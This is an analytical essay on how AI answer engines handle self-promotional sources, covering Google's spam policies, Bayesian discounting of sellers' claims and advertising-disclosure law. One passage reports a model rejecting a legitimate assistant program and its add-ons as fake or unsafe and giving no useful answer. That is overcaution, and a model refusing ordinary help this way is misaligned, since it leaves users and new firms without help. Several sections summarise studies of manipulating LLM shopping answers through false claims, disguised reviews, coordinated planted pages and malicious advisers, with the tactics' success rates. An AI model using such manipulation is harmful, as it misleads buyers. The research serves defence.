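Google's AI Overviews still cited self-promotional lists in the spring of 2026. Ray later ran 100 queries for the best software of various kinds on three dates between April and June, a period that spans the policy change. SEO Day's *Self-promo listicles* reports that 80 of the queries triggered an AI Overview and that these lists appeared among the sources 323 times. In 224 of those cases, or 69%, the overview cited the list without recommending the firm that published it.

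That 69% may overstate how poorly the tactic works. If a category has thirty vendors and an answer names eight, most go unnamed whatever they publish. A fair test would compare vendors that published a list with similar vendors that didn't.

### False positives, small firms and displaced promotion

A filter that looks accurate can still remove mostly legitimate pages when the pages it targets are rare. Accounts in the Chinese network had written 4.5% of the pages that assistants cited. Suppose a filter catches 90% of such pages and wrongly flags 5% of all others (both rates are invented). Out of 1,000 cited pages, it would catch about 40 of the network's 45 and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 955, so more than half of the pages it removed would be legitimate. A more cautious filter that wrongly flagged only 1% would make about ten such mistakes, but it would probably miss more of the network's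 pages.

Sites demoted by mistake may wait a long time to recover. PPC Land described a meeting between Google staff and independent publishers whose sites had collapsed after a ranking update. The staff acknowledged that the algorithm had unintentionally hurt good sites, but offered neither compensation nor a faster recovery.

Small firms face a different problem, because training data seldom covers them and their own pages may be the only source. If a new chair maker has no reviews, shop listings or forum threads, an engine that excludes the maker's own pages will have no information about its chairs. The same rule would do little harm to Spectrum and Google Fiber, which the training data already covers. A blanket ban on self-praise therefore helps established brands, including those that became established through advertising.

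Firms can also respond to demotion by moving their self-promotion to other sites. A list on Firm B's own website carries Firm B's name. If Google demotes it, Firm B's obvious next step is to put the same praise on a forum, a partner's blog or an account that poses as a reviewer, where neither Alice nor the engine can easily tell that it comes from Firm B. Reddit is a likely destination, since in Seer's data its share of ChatGPT's citations nearly tripled while the share going to listicles dipped.

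Google's rules cover some of these destinations better than others. Its policy against user-generated spam covers planted forum posts, but its policy on content that borrows another site's reputation exempts forums and press release services as such, both of which GEO providers can use. Google treats moving penalized material to another part of the same site as a possible attempt at evasion. Moving it to a different established site clears the first site, according to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024).

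### The fight over publishers' commercial pages

Google's site reputation abuse policy has caused more trouble than any of the company's other spam rules. Although it was meant to stop manipulation, it has led to a legal dispute about commerce.

Google generally assumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its domain, so a page on a respected newspaper's site starts with an advantage that the same page would lack elsewhere. People who work in search engine optimization (SEO), the trade of raising pages in search results, call exploiting this advantage "parasite SEO". Google's standard example is a payday lender that pays a respected website to host its material so that both readers and ranking systems treat it as the website's own.

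In March 2024 Google named this "site reputation abuse" and prohibited it. The policy covers third-party content that appears on a host site mainly because of the host's established ranking signals. Manual actions began that May, and Google widened the policy in November. In January 2025 a wave of manual actions reached Europe, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). One observer in Italy reported that nearly all the white-label sections, which outside companies produce under a publication's name, had disappeared from the search results.

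Publishers said that Google was punishing an ordinary way of paying for journalism. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission, and three European publishers' associations called for an investigation. *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) recounts examples from Richard Reeves, who heads a trade association for online publishers. One publisher brought all its voucher work in-house as soon as Google announced the policy, but it still received a manual penalty, and its voucher traffic never recovered. Google also counted freelancers as third parties, so publishers could not tell how much freelance work they could use without being penalized.

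ActMeraki's lawyer, Thomas Höppner, went further. He argued that Google had launched its own coupon services directly after penalizing its rivals in that market.

Google defended its policy by arguing that the content deceives people. In a November 2025 post, it described a pay-to-play scheme, said that many smaller creators supported the policy, and cited a German court that had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid and reasonable. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) is a near-parody of that post, repeating its sentences with the roles reversed. Google's spammer, who pays a publisher to exploit its good ranking, is replaced by a struggling newspaper that hosts a partner's content and uses its own reputation to fund its reporting.

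Publishers and Google largely agree that a company pays to appear under a trusted name and that its page ranks better as a result. Publishers regard that reputation as theirs to sell. Google objects that the buyer also gets a search ranking, which the publisher has no right to sell, and that a searcher who sees a newspaper's name may think the newspaper is vouching for the advertised product. I can't settle this from the commercial relationship alone, since a tested product guide and a copied casino page can rest on the same kind of contract.

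On 13 November 2025 the European Commission announced an investigation into Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that places duties on the largest platform companies. These include giving businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to a search engine and treating them equally in ranking. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels opens probe into Google ‘demoting’ some publishers in search results* (2025), the Commission said that Google was demoting publishers' sites when they included content from commercial partners, and that the policy appeared to hit a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. SBC News' *Google hit with EU probe over suspected ‘demoting’ of news sites* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper that works with a betting firm on offers for its readers, then sees that section drop so far in the results that users cannot find it. The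 Commission aimed to finish within twelve months, and a breach could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Google offered changes to its site reputation policy in the spring of 2026 and announced them on 28 August in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, manual actions under this policy have had no effect on results shown to users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, but they still apply elsewhere. In the EEA, Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.

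In *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, Rijo (2026) compares separation to withdrawing a subsidy. Suppose a newspaper hosts a copied casino guide and a carefully tested voucher page, and a Google reviewer decides that both are there to benefit from the newspaper's ranking. In this invented example, the newspaper's reputation adds 0.09 to each page's score, a manual action subtracts 0.30, and the cutoff is 0.74.

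| Page | With the newspaper's reputation | After separation | After a manual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied casino guide | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Tested voucher page | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Separation drops the casino guide and keeps the voucher page, while a manual action removes both. Separation is better targeted in principle, but it is slower and less certain because Google says it isn't automatic and gives no timetable. The casino guide stays at 0.77 until separation takes effect.

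Google also published fuller guidance on how its reviewers decide, and two of its three worked examples address the publishers' complaints about vouchers and freelancers. Reviewers are unlikely to act against a coupon section that a publisher curates with a partner, labels as commercial and takes responsibility for, or against a freelancer's cooking articles that contain affiliate links and are overseen by the news site. Outside the EEA, they are likely to act against an unsigned article about CBD oils that a business publication has copied from a marketplace and does not link to from any of its own sections. Commercial content can therefore pass if the host visibly takes responsibility for it. An answer engine could also try to check for this.

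The Commission's spokesman welcomed what he called the repeal of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). He did not say the investigation was closed, and the investigation's twelve-month target passed in November 2026. Google changed course after talks with the Commission, so the change does not settle whether the old penalty broke the law. Google still maintains that reading the DMA too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

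The same spam policies cover AI Overviews, so the split presumably extends to them. Google could then use a sponsored page it has penalized to answer a question in Berlin, but not to answer the same question in Boston.

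## Using an interested source while discounting its claims about itself

An answer engine should discount a maker's page selectively, because the maker is a reliable source on only some points. ErgoChair knows its chair's seat height, price and warranty better than any magazine does, and it will be the first to know which serial numbers it is recalling. But its claim that the chair is the best on the market is almost no evidence of quality, because it would say the same about a mediocre chair.

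Wikipedia already makes roughly this distinction. Its verifiability policy lets editors use a self-published source for facts about the publisher, provided the material is not unduly self-serving and makes no exceptional claims or claims about third parties. There must also be no reasonable doubt about who wrote it, and the article must not rest mainly on such sources. ErgoChair's website would be acceptable for the seat height. Firm B's "best office chairs" list would fail two of the conditions, because it praises Firm B and ranks its rivals. Wikipedia's volunteers can argue on a talk page about what counts as unduly self-serving, but an engine has only seconds to decide, so it needs a rule closer to a calculation.

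### How far a claim should move the reader

Suppose Alice is choosing among five chairs and has no reason to prefer any of them, so she gives ErgoChair's a 20% chance of being the best. ErgoChair says that it is. A maker would say so with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

P(best, given the claim) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 21%

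An independent tester picks the chair with probability 0.70 if it is the best and 0.075 if it isn't. The same calculation gives 0.14 / 0.20, or a 70% chance that the chair is the best if the tester picks it. The difference comes from the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.06 for the maker and 9.3 for the tester.

The table applies the rule to other statements. All the probabilities are invented, and Alice starts at 20% each time.

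| Statement | Probability of the statement if true | Probability if false | Alice's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker: "Ours is the best chair" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 21% |
| Independent tester: "This is the best chair" | 0.70 | 0.075 | 70% |
| Maker: "It has a ten-year warranty" | 0.95 | 0.02 | 92% |
| Maker: "We are recalling it because of a fault" | 0.60 | 0.001 | 99% |

The maker is a very reliable source in the last two rows. A false warranty claim would bring complaints and refunds, and no firm announces a fault that its product doesn't have. The absence of a recall notice is weaker evidence, since firms can be slow to admit faults. With these numbers, it would lower Alice's estimate of the chance of a fault from 20% to 9%.

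So an engine has to discount individual claims rather than whole websites. If it gave ErgoChair's domain a single trust score, it would overrate the boast or underrate the warranty. It also has to identify who is making each claim. If ErgoChair puts its boast in what looks like an independent review and the engine doesn't detect this, it will raise its estimate to 70% when it should have stayed at 21%. If it treats three such pages as reviews by separate testers, its estimate will reach 99.5%.

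### What a seller leaves out

Firms more often omit an awkward fact than lie about it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses what a buyer can learn from sellers who provide only verifiable information but choose what to provide.

Suppose a market has chairs of quality 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller can show a genuine test certificate or say nothing. If Alice treats a chair without a certificate as average, she rates it 3. Sellers of 4s and 5s then do better by showing their certificates. The chairs without certificates are now 1s, 2s and 3s, with an average of 2, so sellers of 3s show theirs. The average of the rest is 1.5, so sellers of 2s show theirs too. Only sellers of 1s stay silent, so Alice can infer the quality of every chair.

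The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If a seller proves only that its chair is "at least 3", Alice should read that as 3, because the seller of a 4 would have proved "at least 4". She should assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has shown. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a buyer may not need competing sellers if she reasons this way, knows which relevant facts to ask about, and knows what the seller wants.

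A naive buyer keeps rating silent sellers at 3, so sellers whose products are 1s or 2s stay silent and pass as average. Competition can help, because if Firm B's chair is a 2 and Firm C can publish the certificate that proves it, Firm C will. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, restating a condition from Milgrom and Roberts's work, say that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known.

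That condition often fails. Suppose the foam in every chair goes flat after three years. No chair maker gains by mentioning it, so a naive Alice won't hear about it however many makers compete for her. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed buyer, though it helps when the sellers' interests are opposed enough.

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A sceptical customer would wonder about the charts the salesman left in his briefcase. An engine could be similarly sceptical of Firm B's comparison table and check whether it omits columns a neutral tester would have included.

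### Where the reasoning breaks on the open web

The argument depends on sellers being unable to lie, and on the web they can. The promoters of the Apollo-9 wristband, for example, made up the whole product. The argument also depends on Alice knowing who is speaking, which a firm can prevent by publishing through accounts that seem unconnected to it.

Missing information is also harder to interpret. In the certificate example, a missing certificate means that the seller chose not to show it, but an answer engine may lack a fact only because the page containing it fell below the cutoff. An engine that always treated missing facts as unfavorable would penalize firms for its own retrieval failures, and small firms with few pages would suffer most. It can reduce this problem by searching specifically for the missing fact before drawing a conclusion.

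Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, measured how much a seller can sway a model when the seller is free to lie and disguise itself. They wrote 600 shopping questions, 100 of them about office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping research tool to gather products and sources for each. They then rewrote one seller's page at a time to promote a product that failed one of the buyer's requirements or was a worse fit than the best option. Every other source stayed truthful.

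The 22 kinds of rewrite included false claims that a product met a requirement, pages that left out an important limitation, and seller's pages presented as independent buyer's guides. The most effective kind raised the flawed product's rate of reaching the model's top three by 83.2 percentage points.

One defence, a prompt that told the model to require clear support for important claims, lowered the flawed product's top-three rate by at most 15.1 points. Making the model check each important claim against supporting and conflicting sources before ranking anything worked better, lowering the rate by up to 39.2 points. In one example, the seller of a meeting transcription tool claims that its cheapest plan includes single sign-on, but a pricing source shows that it doesn't. The check catches the false claim because the engine has a second source to compare. A new firm that nobody else has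 written about may have no such source.

None of the defences restored the results to what they were before the rewriting. One of them, fairly close to Wikipedia's rule, was to ignore commands such as "rank this product first" but keep the supported facts from the same page.

### Whether models discount self-interest

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a formal theory of how a listener should treat a motivated speaker. The theory assumes that the speaker chooses what to say according to

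λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's gain)

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. A sensible listener works backwards. If the speaker earns a large commission and λ is probably low, a recommendation says little about the product.

In short written scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the researchers varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker stood to earn. Four leading models, including GPT-4o, discounted the advice much as people do, and their judgements correlated with people's at above 0.9.

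The researchers then tested three models on 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. In separate conversations, they asked each model how good the product was, how trustworthy the channel was, and how much the deal benefited the channel. A model that discounts consistently should rate products lower when it distrusts the channel and thinks the deal benefits the channel more. The correlation between the models' ratings and the theory's predictions ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation to 0.31 at best. The fit was also worse for long segments than for short ones, which is a concern for engines that read whole web pages.

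These correlations measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other, and nobody checked whether the products were good. The models are also old, but newer ones aren't necessarily better at this. The three reasoning models Wu and colleagues tried on the short scenarios did worse than the leading ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1 followed the theory fairly well when deciding for itself (0.79) but not at all when advising a user (−0.14), which is what an answer engine does.

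*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. In one of its three tasks, a model had to pick the best deal from real classified advertisements that included a scam, after a second model offered it advice. When the adviser had a hidden goal of making the model choose badly, the success rate fell by 46 points in this task and by an average of 41 points across all three.

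But the models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated malicious advisers' proposals −0.47 on average and helpful advisers' proposals 0.54. They didn't make this judgement unprompted. This fits the *SafeGEO* result, where making the model check claims before ranking helped far more than telling it to be careful. The test had only ten shopping tasks, though, and an adviser who knows the right answer and argues against it is harder to deal with than most company blogs.

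Robinson and colleagues built a procedure that forces the judgement. One query extracts the action that the adviser wants. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the adviser's arguments; call this rating *v*. A third decides what the model would do without advice. The procedure then updates a trust score for the adviser. Starting from 0.5, with the researchers' settings, the first update is

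new trust = 0.5 + 0.5 × |*v*| × ((1 + *v*)/2 − 0.5)

The model follows the adviser only if this trust score exceeds the model's own expected success rate, about 0.7. At the average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, the score rises to only 0.57, so the model ignores the helpful adviser. Even a perfect rating of 1 raises the score to just 0.75. When a model has only one decision to make, as in the shopping task, this procedure leads it to ignore nearly all advice.

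This helps explain why the procedure recovered 36 points of performance when the adviser was malicious but lowered performance by 17 points when the adviser was helpful. Just warning the model that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points with a malicious adviser and lost 16 with a helpful one. A shopping engine with the same settings would avoid most scams but also discard much of what honest sellers could tell it.

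### When several sources seem to agree

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often models endorse a planted product, meaning they recommend it to the user. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and inserted planted pages into real search results in six ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the planted product, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%.

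Instructions hidden in a page's code almost never worked, but pages that imitated agreement sometimes did. Three results supporting the product, which appeared to come from an institution, a news site and a forum, succeeded in 24.8% of cases on average. The rate rose to 37.2% when the pages also cited each other.

When the researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash with one, two and three different planted pages, the pages succeeded in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases. This increase matches the Bayesian example, in which three apparent testers bring Alice to near certainty. Repeating the same page made no difference, but the model did not discount different pages that served the same seller. The ranking of the three pages did not matter, whereas Luo and Chen found that a single altered page had almost no effect when it ranked low. Agreement between several pages may make up for a low position.

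A defensive prompt helped, but not enough. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 31.4% to 24.6% and MiniMax M2.7's from 17.4% to 6.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite its perfect score, did poorly in an extra test where the researchers asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real personal assistant program, and left the search results unaltered. Claude rejected the program or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases and gave no useful answer in any. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten properly, but once the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, it recommended that add-on all ten times. Claude did not reject the few other tools the researchers tried, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. Still, a model that rejects everything unfamiliar would score perfectly on a test of resistance to planted pages but would not help a new firm or its customers.

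### Cited but not recommended

Google may already discount self-promotion in its AI Overviews. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (Ray, 2026) describes a pattern in which Google cites a company's page without recommending the company. For the query "best help desk software", for example, Google cited a list in which the software firm Pylon ranked itself first, above Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout. Google recommended those three but not Pylon.

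The Bayesian example predicts this. Pylon's praise of Pylon has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but Pylon has no obvious reason to praise Zendesk, so the mention of Zendesk is better evidence. If Google relied on that mention, it would be using the list as a source about third parties, which Wikipedia prohibits. Praise of a rival deserves more weight than criticism of one, because criticism serves the publisher just as much as self-praise does. But even the praise isn't very strong evidence, because a firm picks the rivals for its list. It may choose famous names because buyers search for them and leave out the small competitor it is worried about.

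Ray thinks that Google changed something and now bases recommendations on how much other sites discuss a brand. In the categories she examined, the recommended firms usually had many more links and mentions elsewhere. But she gives no rate from before April 2026, so her data can't show a change. A simpler explanation is that the model knows Zendesk from its training and would name it whatever Pylon published. In that case Google isn't discounting Pylon's claim, and might not discount the same claim from a famous firm. Ray did find that some established firms, such as Monday, were both cited and recommended.

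An experiment by Ahrefs gives better evidence, because the company created the pages itself. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes 34 pages that Ahrefs published on five websites to promote its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, and an existing product, Brand Radar. Makosiewicz then tracked 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot until the end of May 2026.

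The pages helped the conference. After they were published, Evolve appeared in 72 combinations of question and assistant where it had never appeared before, and 82% of these new mentions came in answers that cited one of Ahrefs' pages, compared with 6% for the established Ahrefs brand. For one question, Copilot named Evolve in almost no answers before the pages went live and in 65% by May, while ChatGPT never named it.

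Even so, 43% of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference didn't mention Evolve, and Makosiewicz reports that the assistants recommended other conferences from the same pages. For the pages about Ahrefs' tools, the figure was 11%. He counted any use of the word "Ahrefs" as a mention of the product but only the exact name "Ahrefs Evolve" as a mention of the conference, so the gap overstates how much better the established product did. When an assistant found a conference page but didn't cite it, 74% of answers left Evolve out.

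Some of the 72 new mentions may be chance, because the baseline lasted only six days and there was no similar conference without such pages for comparison. But the experiment shows that a maker's page can be useful. Evolve is a conference about search engine optimization, and its organizer is the natural source for that fact. The assistants named it in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO conferences and in 15.8% of those about the best marketing conferences, where it fits less well. However, they had little evidence beyond Ahrefs' word that it is one of the best.

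### When third-party coverage counts for too much

An engine that gives less weight to what makers say has to rely more on other sources. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) compared AI search with ordinary Google results and found that AI search had an "overwhelming bias" towards earned media, meaning reviews and other independent publications, over brands' own pages and social media. Google's results were more balanced. The preference was strongest in Claude and ChatGPT and weaker in Gemini and Perplexity.

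This doesn't hold for every market. In the home internet study, ChatGPT relied on the providers' own sites far more than Gemini did. The questions probably explain much of the difference between markets, since providers are the obvious source for the price of a broadband plan. A single figure for how much engines rely on makers is therefore unlikely to fit every market.

Where the preference exists, it favours firms that already get coverage. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes big, authoritative brands as likely to be cited whatever they do, while small firms and start-ups struggle. Chen and Chen call this "big brand bias". Chen and Koudas cite earlier research in which engines preferred global brands to local ones, and incumbents' products to equivalent ones from newer firms.

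Some of this preference is reasonable, because a chair that ten reviewers have tested is a safer recommendation than one that nobody has tested. But an engine can easily mistake the absence of a good review for a rejection. Using the tester's figures from the table, Alice's estimate should fall from 20% to 7.5% if an independent tester tried ErgoChair's chair and picked another, but stay at 20% if no tester tried it. An engine that treats both cases as rejections will keep new firms out, however good their chairs are.

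Third-party coverage isn't always independent either. Tang and colleagues found that agencies in China advertise placement on a dozen content platforms as a way to get recommendations from AI assistants. Discounting ErgoChair's own page gives the company a reason to hire such an agency, just as demoting the page does.

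## Advertising labels and undisclosed interests: what the law requires

Since February 2026, firms have been able to buy advertisements in ChatGPT, which OpenAI labels. But Alice may read a sentence taken from ErgoChair's own website just above an ErgoChair ad, and only the ad will be labeled. Most rules against hidden advertising depend on whether anyone was paid, and who, so they cover the advertising an operator sells much better than the sources its engine uses.

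### What the operators sell

OpenAI started testing ads on 9 February with logged-in American adults who use the free version of ChatGPT or the low-cost Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to ads. If several ads fit, it shows the most relevant one first. By August, advertisers could bid for views or clicks, or have the system aim for sales, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Price therefore presumably matters as well as relevance, but OpenAI doesn't explain in either announcement how it weighs the two.

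ChatGPT ads reached 31 European countries on 24 August. Digiday reported that they came late to Europe because its privacy law generally requires explicit consent for personalised targeting. A week after the European launch, the ad business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

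OpenAI's central promise is "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence answers. It also says that ads appear in a separate, labelled box. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* includes screenshots from May 2026 that show a Volkswagen ad under an answer about the best self-driving cars and a Hilton ad under an answer about sights in Washington. The Volkswagen ad is marked as sponsored, with a line repeating that ads do not influence answers and a link explaining how OpenAI personalises ads. The Hilton ad lacks that link. Snyder is privacy counsel at the NAI, a self-regulatory body for advertising technology companies, and NAI members Criteo, Kargo and Adobe work with OpenAI on these ads. His criticism of the uneven disclosures therefore carries more weight than his praise for the rest.

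The promise is about payments to OpenAI, so OpenAI can keep it even when an answer relies on a page that Volkswagen wrote or a reviewer who earns commission from Volkswagen. But OpenAI also describes its answers as "independent and unbiased", and a user could easily take those words to cover the sources too.

Google has put ads in AI Overviews since 2024 and later added them to AI Mode. Microsoft has run ads in Copilot since 2023, when it was still called Bing Chat. Perplexity tried sponsored follow-up questions, in which the advertiser paid for the suggested question and the engine wrote the reply, but it has since backed away from advertising. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected ads in its assistant, Claude, and attacked the idea in a Super Bowl campaign.

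### The American test for disguised ads

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC, which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect the consumer's decision. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) applies this test to ads that look like something else. These ads include native advertising, which the FTC describes in its guide for businesses as content that resembles the news, reviews or entertainment around it.

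The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a disclosure counts only if readers notice and understand it. In 1967 it considered a newspaper column that described local restaurants, down to the chef's name and the price of dinner, but was really advertising. It suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type next to the column, but added that some ads copy a news article so exactly that this caption would not stop them from deceiving readers. More recently it took action against websites that imitated news reports about diet pills. One had "Advertorial" in small print at the top, but the FTC still called the format deceptive.

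FTC staff wrote guidance for search engines in 2002 and updated it in 2013, and the commissioners endorsed it in 2015. Its premise is that people expect a search engine to choose results by relevance, using impartial criteria. Under the guidance, a search engine should make clear when payment affects whether a result appears or how high it ranks. The staff sent the 2013 version to both general and specialised search engines, with a cover letter telling them that some or all of it might apply to their business models (FTC, 2013).

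The letter says a label must state explicitly that the result is advertising, be large enough to notice, and sit near the result it describes, as eWeek reported. The staff wanted the label directly in front of the ad or in the upper-left corner of the ad block, according to the law firm Ifrah Law. The staff had noticed that labels were getting smaller and were often in the top right-hand corner, according to The Next Web (2013).

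ChatGPT's ad label used to read "Sponsored" and sit in the recommended place, at the top left of the box. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed it to "Ad" and moved it to the right-hand side in June 2026. The change is unlikely to be deceptive by itself, because "Ad" is the plainer word and the ad still has its own box below the answer. The letter is also not binding. To win a case, the FTC would have to show that users were likely to mistake the ad for part of the answer. A good test would be to show people the old and new boxes and ask them afterwards what was paid for.

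The staff also expected the principle to apply to later forms of search, including voice assistants. If Alice asks a voice assistant for a chair, a small written label would not help her, so the assistant would have to say the disclosure aloud.

### Firms that own their reviewer

American law is also fairly strict about false independence, the kind in which ErgoChair pays for a review under an invented physiotherapist's name.

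In 2017 the FTC settled with two brothers who sold trampolines. It alleged that they had recommended their own brands on review sites they set up and presented as independent, with names such as Trampoline Safety of America. The 2015 statement describes a similar case against NourishLife, which sold dietary supplements for children and ran a website that looked like an independent scientific resource on a health condition. In both cases the deception was hiding that the seller had written the praise.

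LendEDU's position was closer to that of an answer engine's operator, because its website compared student loans and other financial products but it didn't sell the loans itself. It told visitors that its information was objective and unbiased. The FTC alleged that lenders could pay for better rankings and ratings, and that LendEDU's staff, relatives and friends had written most of its own favourable reviews on Trustpilot. LendEDU settled for $350,000 in 2020.

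These were settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC also took years to reach them, one company at a time. In 2024 it adopted a rule on reviews and testimonials that lets it seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. One section prohibits a business from falsely presenting a website or organisation it controls as a source of independent reviews or opinions about a category that includes its own products. The trampoline sites would plainly violate it. Firm B's "best office chairs" list probably doesn't if it sits on Firm B's blog under Firm B's name, unless the text claims the ranking is independent.

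The rule's wording could conceivably cover an operator too. If an operator promised impartial answers and then had its engine recommend the operator's own travel service, the engine would be a website under the operator's control, giving opinions about a category that includes the operator's own product. This would be an unusual use of the rule, which the FTC wrote with sham review sites in mind.

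### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steered answers

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy and took comments until the end of the month. The FTC argues that AI companies have spent years marketing their systems as aiming for the best possible answer, so a company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal deceives its users. *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026), by the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that the proposal does not target ordinary errors caused by a model's limits. Under the proposal, a company may pursue other goals if it tells users prominently, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the company departs from what users expect, the more visible the disclosure must be.

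The FTC's statement is mostly about politics. Its main example is a model whose developers train it to correct "historical injustices" in a factual answer, and it singles out a Colorado law on AI. In Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), Mike Masnick calls the statement unconstitutional, arguing that the FTC offers no evidence of what consumers expect and that the Supreme Court has told the government not to "un-bias" private speech.

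The reasoning still extends to commerce, because it covers undisclosed objectives in general, "including ideological objectives", as National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) puts it. An operator that quietly favoured its advertisers would fit it well. Masnick's objections are also weaker in commercial cases, because the FTC has held since 2002 that people expect search results to be free of hidden payment, and the First Amendment protects misleading advertising much less than opinion. But an engine's failure to detect that Firm B wrote the list would probably count as an ordinary error. The proposal states how the FTC reads existing law, so it would create no new duties even in final form.

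### Europe and Britain

Annex I of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, so a regulator does not need to show that they misled anybody. Point 11 prohibits a trader from promoting a product through editorial content it has paid for without disclosing the payment. Point 22 prohibits a trader from posing as a consumer or as somebody with no business purpose. Both would fit the Chinese network's accounts, which pose as news outlets and experts, if the network sold to Europeans.

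The EU's Court of Justice has read "payment" in point 11 broadly. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021) it held that free photographs for a magazine could count if there was a definite link between them and the article. But in *RLvS* (2013) it held that the directive could not be used against a newspaper publisher that printed other firms' paid articles, because the publisher was not promoting its own product. Point 11 therefore applies mainly to advertisers, though member states can require publishers to label paid articles under national law. An operator whose engine quotes a paid article would have a good argument that it is no more liable than the publisher.

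Since May 2022, point 11a has prohibited search providers from showing results for a consumer's query without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement, or any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so being the first chair named in a paragraph should count. A higher commission in exchange for a better position also counts as payment, but an ordinary listing fee doesn't. Whether a written answer is a "search result" is open to argument, particularly when the model wrote it without searching. That question matters less for ads as such, because an older EU law on electronic commerce requires any commercial message in an online service to be clearly identifiable.

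The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, contains the most detailed labelling rule, but that rule may not apply to ChatGPT. Article 26 requires online platforms to tell each user, in real time, that something is an ad, who is behind it, who paid for it, and the main reasons they are seeing it. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores what users supply and distributes it to the public, and it defines search engines separately. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. Read literally, Article 26 therefore covers ads on Reddit but not ads in ChatGPT.

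Designation brings other duties, which OpenAI must meet by the end of December 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish an archive of ads under Article 39. The archive must show each ad, who paid for it, when it ran and whom it targeted, and keep it for a year after it last appears. Researchers could then check whether firms that advertise heavily also appear more often in the answers, a comparison outsiders can't make at present. A link between the two wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, since famous firms both buy more ads and earn more mentions.

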